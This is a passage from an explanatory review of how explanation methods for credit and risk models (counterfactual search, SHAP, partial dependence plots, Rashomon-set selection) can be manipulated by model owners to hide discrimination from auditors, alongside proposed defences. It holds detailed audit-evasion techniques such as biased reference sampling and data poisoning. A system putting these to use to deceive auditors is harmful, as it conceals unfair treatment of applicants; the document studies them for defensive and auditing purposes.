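They trained their models in two stages. In the first, they looked for an accurate model and a small alteration $\delta$ to the data that would turn refusals in the favoured group into approvals. In the second, they kept $\delta$ fixed and adjusted the model so that searches starting from real data found changes of about the same average size for both groups, while searches starting from altered data found much smaller changes for the favoured group. They always measured the size of a change from the person's real data.

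For the second stage, they had to know how the result of a search, $A_\theta(x)$, moves when the model's weights $\theta$ change. Where the search stops, the slope of $G$ with respect to $x'$ is zero. If the weights change a little, the stopping point has to move just enough to keep the slope at zero, so

$$\frac{\partial A_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial x'^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial \theta\,\partial x'}.$$

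This formula works without access to the search program's code. It assumes the search has converged, and is approximate if the search stops early.

### What the manipulated models achieved

Slack and colleagues used two datasets. Communities and Crime uses 99 features to describe American communities, and the task is to predict whether each one has violent crime. The disadvantaged group was communities where more than half the residents are black, and the favourable prediction was low risk. On German Credit, the disadvantaged group was women, and the search could change only the seven numerical features.

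They attacked four search methods, training a separate neural network against each. One was Wachter and colleagues' original method, and another was a variant that uses a different distance but also favours few changes. The prototype method adds a term that moves the counterfactual closer to real, favourably classified cases. DiCE produces several different counterfactuals at once; the researchers asked for four and used the closest. The table gives the average costs on Communities and Crime. The methods measure distance differently, so only costs in the same row are comparable.

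| Search method | Majority-black communities | Other communities | Other communities, altered input | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 80.9% |
| Sparse variant | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 77.9% |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 79.2% |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 81.1% |

With the original method, the alteration made the required changes 20 times smaller, although it moved the 99 features by only 0.8 standard deviations in total. The attack did not reduce accuracy for two of the four methods, but for the other two, accuracy fell 2 or 3 points below the unmanipulated network's 81.2%, contrary to the paper's claim of no loss. The manipulation also hid a disparity that an audit would have found. With DiCE, the average size of the changes required by the unmanipulated network was 36.3 for majority-black communities and 11.9 for the others.

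On German Credit, the alteration roughly halved the size of the changes that the explanations suggested. This is weaker evidence, partly because the networks' accuracy of 69% to 72% is about what a bank would get by calling everybody a good risk. The results for the prototype method also contain an error. The printed averages for men and women differ by about 3.5, but the paper gives the difference as 0.06. Slack and colleagues suspect that the attack works better on Communities and Crime because that dataset has more features, which leave more room to shape the model. In a further test with DiCE on Adult Income, the alteration reduced the size of the suggested changes by a factor of 2.1.

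If an auditor collects the explanations that the bank actually sent to men and reruns the search on those men's recorded data, the answers will differ. The attack therefore gets past an audit of the model more easily than an audit of the explanations the bank sent. It also requires the model's owner to know the search method in advance. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because regulators often publish their tests, but they leave open whether training a model against one method would also work against another.

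### Defences and their costs

Since the attack depends on where the search starts, Slack and colleagues tried other starting points on Communities and Crime, training a new manipulated model for each. With the original method, starting from the average of favourably classified cases barely helped, and the alteration still made the required changes 17 times smaller. A random start reduced this factor to 4.3, and starting from the real data with random noise added reduced it to 1.2. They describe adding noise as consistently the most effective option, but on German Credit a random start worked better for three of the four methods.

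With noise added to the search, the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%, which the paper presents as a drawback of the defence. This seems more like a drawback for the attacker, because an honest bank's predictions don't depend on how anyone searches for counterfactuals. The defence's real drawback is that a bank that controls the random noise can rerun the search until it gets an answer it likes.

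Limiting the search to fewer features also weakened the attack. As the researchers cut the number of features searched from 99 to 59, ten at a time, the small changes that would reverse a decision gradually disappeared, with little loss of accuracy. But this defence can remove the features that would reveal discrimination. Using a model with a quarter of the parameters also made the attack much less effective, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

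Requiring counterfactuals to resemble real cases gave less protection. The prototype method partly does this, but the alteration still made the required changes 2.6 times smaller. In a separate test, the counterfactuals found from altered data were the most realistic, so a check for realism would not have flagged them.

Wachter and colleagues recommend showing people several different counterfactuals. In the loan example, a set that included income, debt and address would have told the applicant what she needed to know. However, the bank can still leave the address out of every counterfactual, and the attack worked against DiCE even with four counterfactuals per case. Showing more counterfactuals also reveals more of the model, and Barocas and colleagues describe a tension between making such explanations useful and keeping the model hidden.

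A search guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual would defeat this attack more directly. If the model approves the altered application, the closest counterfactual can't be further from the original than that application is, so the auditor would see the easier change. Slack and colleagues call for methods with such guarantees, but most current methods use shortcuts because an exhaustive search would take too long.

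Some recent work changes the model instead. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes training models so that their counterfactuals are plausible and respect limits on what people can change. This could help an honest lender's applicants, but a dishonest lender could use its control over training to manipulate the explanations, as Slack and colleagues did in their attack. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) lets people ask for a change that would lead to approval with a chosen level of confidence. More confident counterfactuals tend to remain valid after small changes in the model or in how people carry out the advice, but they may be harder for the applicant to achieve. The method also requires a particular type of model, built from readable logical clauses.

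None of these defences stops a bank from choosing among counterfactuals that would each reverse the decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls an explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the provider's own rule. In its main experiment, a provider ran DiCE with ten random seeds on Adult Income and avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, an auditor who reran the program could see that the claim was false. When it claimed to report the one with the fewest changed features, the auditor could detect cherry-picking in none of the first ten cases and only eight of the first 100, because many counterfactuals changed the same number of features.

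Comparing the quality of explanations was even less useful when the auditor didn't know the seeds. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the search that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted search. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, so a restricted search sometimes finds one that changes fewer features.

The paper therefore recommends fixing the procedure before anyone sees the results. Providers would declare the model, search method, ranking rule, seeds and amount of computation, and sectors such as banking would agree on shared standards for these choices. Providers would have less flexibility, and an auditor would need access to the whole procedure to check that they followed it. Even then, as with LIME's settings, an auditor can't see what the provider tried before declaring its choice.

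## Shapley values and the choice of comparison data

A bank can choose among many true counterfactuals, and it often has a choice with Shapley values too, despite the uniqueness theorem mentioned in the first section. The theorem applies only after someone has decided what it means to remove a feature from the calculation. In practice, this usually involves deciding whom to compare the applicant with, and the explanation provider often makes that decision.

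### What the uniqueness theorem covers

The theorem is about games. A game gives every group $S$ of players a value $v(S)$, with zero for the empty group, and the Shapley formula from the first section divides the value of the full group among the players. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a standard version, in which only the Shapley value meets four requirements:

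- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Anonymity: names don't matter, so players who contribute equally get equal shares.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group.
- Linearity: if we add two games together, each player's shares add up too.

The proof starts with games whose value is 1 when every member of a particular team is present and 0 otherwise. Under the dummy requirement, players outside the team get nothing. The members get equal shares that add up to 1, so each member of a team of two gets one half. Every other game is a weighted sum of these team games, so linearity determines its shares too.

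Lundberg and Lee's version for model explanations, described in the first section, has a gap because it drops the requirement of equal treatment. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. If we explain $x_1 x_2 x_3$ by always adding the features in the same order, the last feature gets nearly all the credit, although the three features play identical roles. This method meets Lundberg and Lee's three requirements but doesn't give the Shapley value. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a symmetry requirement included.

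The 2025 proof assumes that the function for removing features has already been chosen. A model needs a value for every feature, so we can't calculate $v(S)$ for a group that leaves out income until we decide what to put in its place. Sundararajan and Najmi list several published methods for doing this that give very different attributions, and conclude that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless as a defence of any one of them.

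They also prove a theorem that does settle how to remove a feature. It adds two requirements: a feature's units must not affect its attribution, and if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. The only method that meets these and the earlier requirements replaces a missing feature's value with the value from a comparison case, but the theorem doesn't specify which comparison case to use.

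### One prediction, three attributions

The first section's example of a loan that requires both a job and a guarantor, $f = x_1 x_2$, shows how much this decision matters. The applicant has both, so the input is (1, 1) and the prediction is 1. Suppose we remove a feature by replacing its value with that of a single comparison case, the baseline. The table shows the game that each baseline produces.

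| Baseline | Neither feature known | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known | Both known | Attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

With the baseline (0, 0), adding $x_1$ first changes nothing, and then adding $x_2$ raises the output to 1. In the reverse order, adding $x_1$ raises the output, so each feature's average contribution is 0.5. With the baseline (0, 1), $x_2$ already has the applicant's value, so only $x_1$ can change the output.

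In every row, the prediction is 1 and the baseline's output is 0, so the total to divide is 1. The theorem also holds in every row, because each baseline defines a different game and each game has exactly one Shapley value.

SHAP usually averages over many comparison cases, called the reference data. If a provider replaces some (1, 0) cases in it with (0, 1) cases, credit moves from $x_2$ to $x_1$. An auditor who looks only at the model's outputs for the reference cases sees zeros both before and after the swap.

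Sundararajan and Najmi regard the free choice of baseline as useful. For a refused applicant who wants advice, they suggest a baseline that matches her on everything she can't change, such as her age, so that attributions go only to features she can change. But the same freedom can hide discrimination. If a bank compares a woman only with other women, this method gives her sex an attribution of zero, even if the model refuses every woman.

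Using conditional expectations, which average over people who share the applicant's known values, doesn't solve the problem. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features, and this version of the Shapley value also gave credit to the seven unused ones. If the data is so detailed that nobody else has exactly the applicant's income, age or debt, any one of these values identifies her, so all the features get equal credit. Averaging over people with similar values helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar those values have to be.

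The provider also decides whether SHAP explains a model's probability, its log-odds or its final decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that this choice can change which feature is most important, and even the sign of an attribution.

### A company that supplies its own comparison group

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in which the choice of comparison data matters. A company gives an auditor its model's outputs for everyone in its data, and the auditor finds that women receive lower scores than men. The company replies that the model doesn't use sex and that the gap comes from acceptable features that happen to differ between the groups.

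To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to compare women with men. Averaged over all pairs of a woman and a man, the attributions add up to the gap between the groups, so the attribution to sex shows how much of the gap comes directly from the model's use of sex. The auditor can query the model, but for privacy reasons the company gives her full records only for a sample that it picks from each group.

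Suppose a bank approves everyone with a high income, as well as low-income men who have a guarantor. It refuses a woman with a low income and a guarantor. Its male customers, all approved, are either low earners with a guarantor or high earners without one. The table gives the attributions for her refusal, rounded to two decimals.

| Feature | Compared with low earners with a guarantor | Compared with high earners without one | 50 men of each kind | 10 low earners and 90 high earners |
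|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | −1 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.40 |
| Income | 0 | −0.83 | −0.42 | −0.75 |
| Guarantor | 0 | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.15 |

If half of the bank's male customers are high earners and half are low earners, Shapley values rank sex first when the comparison data is a representative sample of 100 men, but income first when 90 of the 100 are high earners. The model approves every man in both samples, so no test of its outputs can distinguish the samples.

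This attack works only if the effect of sex depends on other features, as it does here. If the model subtracted the same amount from every woman's score, sex would get the same attribution whichever men were chosen for comparison.

### How the attack chooses the sample

For each man in its data, the company first computes what the attribution to sex would be if he were the only comparison. The attribution for any sample is the average of these numbers over the men in it, so the company gives more weight to the men who make sex look unimportant. If it changed the weights too much, the sample's outputs would look unusual. The attack therefore minimises the size of the attribution plus a penalty for how far the distribution of weighted outputs has moved from the real one. The penalty uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

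The company tries many strengths of the penalty. For each, it draws 100 trial samples and runs the auditor's tests on them. It rejects any weights for which the tests flag 10% or more of the samples, and from the rest it keeps the weights that give the smallest attribution.

Laberge and colleagues adapted this technique from Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), who showed in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* how a company could publish a sample of its decisions that looks fair. A simple method is to draw equal shares of approved men and approved women, but this can distort other features, such as age or postcode, in ways that reveal the bias. Fukuchi and colleagues instead chose the fair-looking sample closest to the full data in Wasserstein distance, and proved that a small distance limits how well a standard test can detect the bias. Their method changes the apparent parity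 gap, whereas the attack on SHAP changes only the explanation of the gap.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with samples of 200, on neural networks, random forests and gradient-boosted trees.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Gap in average prediction | Median reduction in its attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 11–12 points | About 90% |
| Marketing | Age (30 to 60, or not) | 10–11 points | About 90% |
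| Adult Income | Sex | 19–20 points | About 50% |
| Communities and Crime | Whether at least 90% of residents are white | 50–54 points | About 50% |

In one attack on the Adult Income dataset, sex went from having the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative. Drawing random samples for the same amount of time and keeping the best one had a much smaller effect.

The auditor ran two tests on each group's outputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, and the Wald test compares averages. These tests flagged 3.8% to 5.0% of honest samples, and Laberge and colleagues report that the tests consistently failed to detect the fraud. The attack's rule allows a detection rate of up to 10%, so a manipulated sample could be about twice as likely as an honest one to be flagged.

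The attack is limited because it targets a single feature. In the Adult Income dataset, the features for marital status and relationship (which includes the value "wife") also reveal sex. When the researchers tried to hide all three features in preliminary tests, two of the attributions shrank considerably, but the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative.

### Bending a partial dependence plot

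Explanations of a whole model can depend on a reference sample too. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it, we set the feature to the same value $z$ for everyone in the data, average the predictions, and repeat for other values:

$$\widehat{PD}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\text{person } i \text{ with the feature set to } z).$$

In the bank example, we can set everyone's sex in the balanced sample of 100 men to male, then to female. The approval rate falls from 100% to 50%, because the low earners lose their loans. In the sample with 90 high earners, it falls only to 90%.

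Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, altered the data instead of selecting from it, but left the model and the plotted feature unchanged. One of their methods makes many copies of the dataset, adds small random changes to the other features, mixes columns between copies, and keeps the copies whose plots are closest to a chosen shape.

They tested this on a model that predicts heart attacks from 13 features. By altering two other features, they could make the predicted risk appear to rise or fall with age. By altering three, they could hide the model's use of sex, with a plot showing about the same prediction for both sexes, or make the model look suspicious. The average change in the features' distributions was only 0.021 to 0.027 on a scale where zero means no change. If that average includes the features they left alone, the altered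 ones changed by several times that amount.

More complex models were generally easier to attack. Baniecki and colleagues also measured how far they could shift the age plot without aiming for a particular shape. The plot hardly moved for a linear model. For boosted trees, the mean squared change rose from 1 millionth to 321 millionths as the number of trees increased from 10 to 320. Even the larger change is a typical shift of less than 2 percentage points, so it would matter mainly for a fairly flat plot.

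The study assumes that the auditor never sees the original data. Altering records can also produce descriptions of unrealistic people. When Laberge and colleagues used a similar method against SHAP, their tests quickly detected it on two datasets, "Marketing" and "Communities and Crime".

### Letting the auditor draw the sample

The simplest defence is for the auditor to choose the sample. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the auditor already has a list of the model's outputs for everyone. She could pick row numbers at random, ask for those records, and check that the model gives the listed output for each one. This reveals no more personal data than the original arrangement, although the company could still falsify the records or leave people off the list.

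A random sample also has to be large enough. In the bank example, the attribution to sex is −1 against half the men and −0.33 against the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.33. With 100 men, the default maximum for several methods in the SHAP software, the 95% margin of error is about 0.07. A margin of 0.05 requires about 170 men, and a margin of 0.02 about 1,070. Even with 100 men, the biased result of −0.40 is eight standard errors from the true value of −0.67, so a company can't get it by redrawing honest samples.

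### Stronger tests

If the company does choose the sample, tests should cover the features as well as the outputs. In the bank example, a sample with 90% high earners would stand out against a true share of 50%. But the company could choose a less biased sample. With 100 men, it could include about 60 high earners and still pass a standard test at the 5% level, which would bring the attribution to −0.60. With 1,000 men, it could include only about 530, and the attribution would be −0.65.

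*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studied such tests on real data. Its audits measured a fairness ratio, the lower group approval rate divided by the higher one, with 0.8 as the usual pass mark. A supervisor with the full dataset ran seven tests on combinations of features, group membership and decisions. The company altered its data in several ways, drew 100 samples from each altered version, and submitted the fairest sample that passed all seven tests. The samples contained 500 or 1,000 people for Adult Income and 2,000 or 4,000 for the other datasets.

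| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, smaller sample | Best undetected ratio, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

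Doubling the sample helped on every dataset, but a company could still reach the pass mark on three of the seven. Two of these were already close to the pass mark. In the third, bank account fraud, only about 1% of cases are positive, so changing a few records has a large effect.

Of 10,000 samples that the 2019 method of Fukuchi and colleagues produced from Adult Income, only five passed the tests, all at the smaller size. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because they designed the method to remove the parity gap completely, not to find the largest improvement that would go unnoticed.

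Running more tests also produces more false accusations. If seven tests each flag 5% of honest samples and their errors are independent, an honest company fails at least one about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap, but a supervisor would still need to adjust the thresholds, which would let more manipulation through.

These audits didn't involve SHAP. The attack by Laberge and colleagues matches only the outputs, so tests that include features would probably catch it more often. But a company could add the features to its penalty, as Fukuchi and colleagues did. A supervisor who has the full dataset can compute the attributions on her own random sample. Lafargue and colleagues likewise recommend that auditors demand large samples and not let companies choose them freely.

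### Reporting several comparisons

Even with honest sampling, someone has to decide which population to sample from. Reporting attributions against several groups makes this choice visible. For the refused woman, a report could list the attribution for her sex as −1 compared with men with a guarantor and −0.33 compared with high earners. The company can't change either number by mixing the groups in different proportions, and both show that her sex counted against her.

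Real groups are less uniform, so each needs its own sample. With the spread in the bank example, five groups would need about 850 people in total for a margin of 0.05 in each. The auditor also has to choose the groups, since a bank could otherwise report five groups of women and an attribution of zero for each. The checklist by Sarpong and Commey requires disclosing only the reference used, which wouldn't show the attributions other groups would have given.

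An auditor who can query the model can also test its decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, by changing only the sex in each woman's record. In the example, the model would then approve the refused woman's loan. This check needs no reference data, but it can create records unlike any real person's, such as a man listed as a wife, and a company could train its model to make fair decisions on such records.

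## Choosing among equally accurate models for the explanation they give

Even if an auditor fixed the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, a bank could still train many models that predict repayment about equally well, compute an honest explanation of each, and deploy the model whose explanation it likes best. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) named this practice after p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in many ways and reports only the statistically significant results. They imagine a drug company that wants to show its drug has no link to harmful side effects, and an organisation that wants to show a protected characteristic played no part in its decisions.

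The bank reports correct attributions for the model it uses and omits only that other, equally accurate models have different explanations. This differs from the LaundryML attack, which explains a model with a surrogate that makes it look better than it is. An analyst can also choose a model for its explanation without meaning to, by trying models until the explanation looks sensible.

### Three models for one applicant

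Suppose a bank uses people's salary $x_1$ and the monthly deposits into their account $x_2$ to predict how reliably they repay. Both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Repayment equals salary plus random noise with a variance of 1. Deposits typically differ from salary by 0.1. One applicant is 1.2 below average on both features. The table gives her SHAP attributions relative to the average applicant.

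| Model | Mean squared error | Attribution to salary | Attribution to deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.00 | −1.2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1.01 | 0 | −1.2 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 1.01 | −2.4 | +1.2 |

All three models give her −1.2. Depending on which one it deploys, the bank can truthfully tell her that her deposits played no part, that only her deposits counted, or that they counted in her favour. The first section's example of equal features used these same formulas as rival explanations of one model, but here each formula is a separate model, so each explanation is correct.

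The choice raises the bank's error by 1% because deposits and salary are nearly interchangeable. If the typical gap between them were 1 instead of 0.1, the second and third models would have an error of 2, twice that of the first, and the bank would struggle to defend them.

### Picking from a list, or searching on purpose

Sharma and colleagues describe two ways to find an accurate model that gives the explanation an analyst wants. Both use automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings. In cherry-picking, the analyst uses the software to find accurate models, then picks one with the wanted explanation. In a directed search, the analyst gives the software two goals from the start, high accuracy and the wanted explanation, and an optimiser chooses what to try next based on the results so far. Sharma and colleagues call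 a model "defensible" if it is at least as accurate as a random forest with default settings.

They tested both on 23 public datasets, including Adult Income and German Credit. For cherry-picking, they ran standard AutoML software for an hour on each dataset. They then took the forest's most important feature, judged by the average size of its SHAP values, and checked whether the models that beat the forest ranked it below third. For about a third of the datasets, they found no model that beat the forest and ranked the feature below third. For a similar share, almost every model that beat the forest ranked it below third. In this second group the forest seems to be the exception, so an analyst who reported one of the other models would not be hiding much.

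The choice of model can also change the sign of an effect. In data on heart disease, the analyst could choose a model that outperformed the forest and made greater height appear to lower the risk. In other models, including the forest, greater height raised the risk or had no effect.

Sharma and colleagues tested the directed search on the four most important features in each dataset, 92 in all, spending 12 hours trying to make each one look as unimportant as possible. They report that this was on average three times faster than trying models at random. For most features, the directed search matched the random search's best result about three hours sooner, while for the rest the random search was ahead by about 55 minutes. The threefold figure is rough, because a three-hour lead is a threefold speed-up only if the random search needed four and a half hours.

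For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a defensible model. The researchers take this as a sign that these features resist X-hacking. But a model is defensible if it matches the forest's accuracy, whatever its explanation, so the searches may have failed only because that accuracy was hard to match.

On 15 of the 23 datasets, the directed search took less than an hour to find a defensible model whose top three features did not include the forest's top feature. Eight of those searches took less than a minute, and the longest, on German Credit, took 55 minutes. The search found nothing within an hour on the other eight datasets, which include Adult Income and the two with the most features (500 and 1,776). Models for such data take longer to train and explain, so a longer search might have succeeded. Sharma and colleagues had up to 192 processors. They present no evidence that anyone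 has chosen a model this way in practice.

### Which data are most exposed

Simulations confirmed the role of redundant features seen in the salary example. When two features carried much the same information, the researchers could move credit from one to the other without losing accuracy. They could also reverse the sign of a feature's attribution, but only if other features duplicated its information.

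They conclude that nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing accuracy if all the features are independent. This is too strong when accuracy is the share of correct predictions, as it was in their experiments. Suppose salary and savings are each high or low, independently and with equal probability. Half of all borrowers repay only if their salary is high, the other half repay only if their savings are high, and the data can't be used to tell which kind a borrower is. A model that uses only salary and a model that uses only savings are each right 75% of the time, and no model does better. An auditor could rule this out by scoring predicted probabilities instead, because the best probabilities depend on both features.

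*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of "explanation hackability" for AutoML software, based on the largest share of near-optimal models that treat any one feature as important. If that share is small, an analyst has a wide choice of explanations. A large share doesn't rule this out, because it can come from a single feature. For example, if every near-optimal credit model relies on income, the share is 100%, but the importance of sex could still differ greatly between models.

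### Reporting the range over all good models

Instead of explaining one model, an analyst can report how much the explanation varies across the Rashomon set, $R(\epsilon)$. Fisher and colleagues define model class reliance as the range, over this set, of the reliance measure from the first section, $MR(f)$, which divides a model's error with one feature scrambled by its normal error:

$$ \Big[\min_{f \in R(\epsilon)} MR(f),\; \max_{f \in R(\epsilon)} MR(f)\Big].$$

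In the salary example, a margin of $\epsilon = 0.01$ admits all three models. Scrambling deposits does not change the error of the model that uses only salary, so its reliance on deposits is 1. It raises the error of the model that uses only deposits from 1.01 to 3.01, so that model's reliance is about 3. Across all linear models within the margin, reliance also ranges from about 1 to 3, so we cannot tell from the data whether deposits matter.

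The range does not show whether models use a variable in opposite directions. The model $2x_1 - x_2$ also has a reliance of about 3 on deposits, although it counts them in the opposite direction. Someone also has to choose the margin and the type of model, and the range is hard to calculate. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear and kernel-based models but leave neural networks as an open problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures over a Rashomon set are unstable, so the range itself can be unreliable.

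The same approach works for other quantities. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes "hacking intervals", which give the range of any statistic over the set, including the prediction for one person. A refused applicant might care most about the range of predictions for her, since it could show that an equally accurate model would have approved her.

### Keeping only what is true of every good model

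In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose telling people only what holds for every model in the Rashomon set. For each feature, they compute the lowest and highest attribution that any good model gives it. If both are negative, they report that the feature counted against the person. If the signs differ, they leave the feature out. They rank one feature above another only if it is more important in every good model, which gives a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs stay unranked.

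To show why averaging is not enough, they trained five neural networks on artificial data in which two features play identical roles. Four networks gave the second feature more weight than the first, and so did the average. The fifth network, which was the second most accurate, gave the first feature more weight. The partial order correctly leaves the two features unranked.

Laberge and colleagues also applied the method to two defendants whose COMPAS scores the news organisation ProPublica had contrasted in its reporting on racial bias. A 22-year-old black man with no prior offences scored 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences scored 3. The researchers fitted their own models to COMPAS scores. In the best-fitting model, race helped to explain the younger man's higher score. When they included models whose loss was up to 2% higher, race raised his score in some and lowered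 it in others. Age raised it in all of them and was always the most important feature. They warn against treating this as a finding about COMPAS itself, which uses 137 factors, while their models use seven.

As this caution suggests, both methods are of limited use to someone who wants to contest a decision. They describe what the data can support, so they would give the same range or partial order whichever good model the bank had deployed. That suits a scientist who wants to know which factors predict heart disease, but an applicant wants to know about the model that refused her. If that model relied on her sex, it doesn't help her to learn that other good models would not have.

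A provider could use the method to hide a feature's effect. In the salary example, with a margin of 0.001, the applicant's salary counts against her in every good linear model. With a margin of 0.01, the set includes the model that uses only deposits, so the method no longer reports the statement about salary. Laberge and colleagues recommend plotting how many statements remain at each margin, then picking a margin where a slight increase would not remove many more. If the bank published that plot, an auditor could check whether it had chosen an unnecessarily wide margin.

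### Registering the analysis in advance

Scientists guard against p-hacking by publishing their analysis plan before they see the results. Sharma and colleagues think this could also work against X-hacking if the plan covers all the models and settings that the software may try. Publishing a plan works best when the data do not exist yet. A bank already has its records, so it could search first and then register the procedure that gave the explanation it wanted, as it could with LIME's settings. An auditor could make this harder by running the registered procedure on later applicants, though a procedure that always leaves out deposits would still pass that test.

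They also suggest that a reviewer with access to the data run a separate AutoML search and draw a histogram of the feature's SHAP results across all the good models. A reported value far out in the tail would be a sign that the analyst had selected it. However, some honest values also fall in the tails, and the reviewer's models may not represent those that analysts in the field would use. The histogram also wouldn't reveal selection if most good models shared the convenient explanation, as in the datasets where almost every model that beat the forest ranked the forest's top feature lower.

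### Whether explanations can tell good models apart

If explanations reliably showed how equally accurate models differ, an auditor could use them to choose between the models. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* shows that some popular measures of explanation quality can't help with this. For example, of two linear models that make similar predictions, one might have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other 0.5 and 0.3. Measures that compare an explanation with these weights only by rank and sign give it the same score for both models, because the first feature has the larger weight in each model and all the weights are positive.

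The paper's own test is AXE, the nearest-neighbour check mentioned in the section on rule lists. It finds the real cases most similar to the applicant on the features an explanation names, then checks whether the model's decisions on those cases predict its decision on her. AXE made no mistakes in the replicated attack described in the next section, while of two measures that work by altering inputs, one failed in three of ten tests and the other in seven.

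AXE would not catch X-hacking, because the explanation fits the model. It also has trouble with redundant features. People with similar salaries have similar deposits, so an explanation based on salary and one based on deposits would get nearly the same score, whichever feature the model uses. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* treats low agreement between two models' attributions as evidence, but not proof, that their predictions have different grounds.

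### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation that people still need must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, people can't tell whether their own case is one of them. A model that people can read directly doesn't need a separate explanation that might not match it.

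Rudin's main example is a rule list that CORELS, the algorithm behind LaundryML, produced from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everybody else. On that data it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

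Rudin answers the usual objection that simple models are less accurate by pointing to the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. If that set is very large, some of its models are probably simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why this should happen with noisy outcomes, such as whether someone repays a loan. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, so analysts turn to simpler types of model, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that researchers have proved the link between noise and large Rashomon sets only in specific cases, and that large sets correlate with the existence of simple, accurate models. Having many equally accurate models to choose from makes X-hacking possible, but it is also a reason to doubt that a bank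 needs a black box.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and one won a prize.

The argument is weaker for images and language, where the correct answer is rarely a matter of chance and complicated neural networks do much better than simple models. Rudin accepts that large Rashomon sets may be less common there. Even for loans, where the argument implies that a good simple model probably exists, finding it can take expertise and heavy computation.

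### Picking an interpretable model for its looks

A provider that uses an interpretable model can still choose among equally accurate ones. Rudin considers this an advantage, because an expert can pick the most readable of many equally accurate decision trees. But a bank could also pick the one that looks most innocent. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives examples of rule lists with similar accuracy but quite different parity gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set (the set of similarly accurate models). It proposes fixing, before training, the list of concepts that the model must use. This narrows the choice of models but gives power to whoever writes the list.

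Suppose a bank has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and 450 of the women but 50 of the men work part-time. It finds three equally accurate rules. The first refuses all women, the second refuses everyone who works part-time, and the third refuses everyone with a missed payment, which is half of the men and half of the women. The second rule does not mention sex, but it approves 90% of men and 10% of women. People who see only which features a rule uses may not notice such a proxy, as Goyal and colleagues found with women's colleges.

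This objection shows that a readable model can still be unfair, but it doesn't justify using a black box instead. The bank decides using the rule it shows, so if it picks the rule about missed payments to look fair, its decisions actually have no parity gap. Anyone with the rule and the applicants' records can compute the gap without querying the model or trusting an explanation method.

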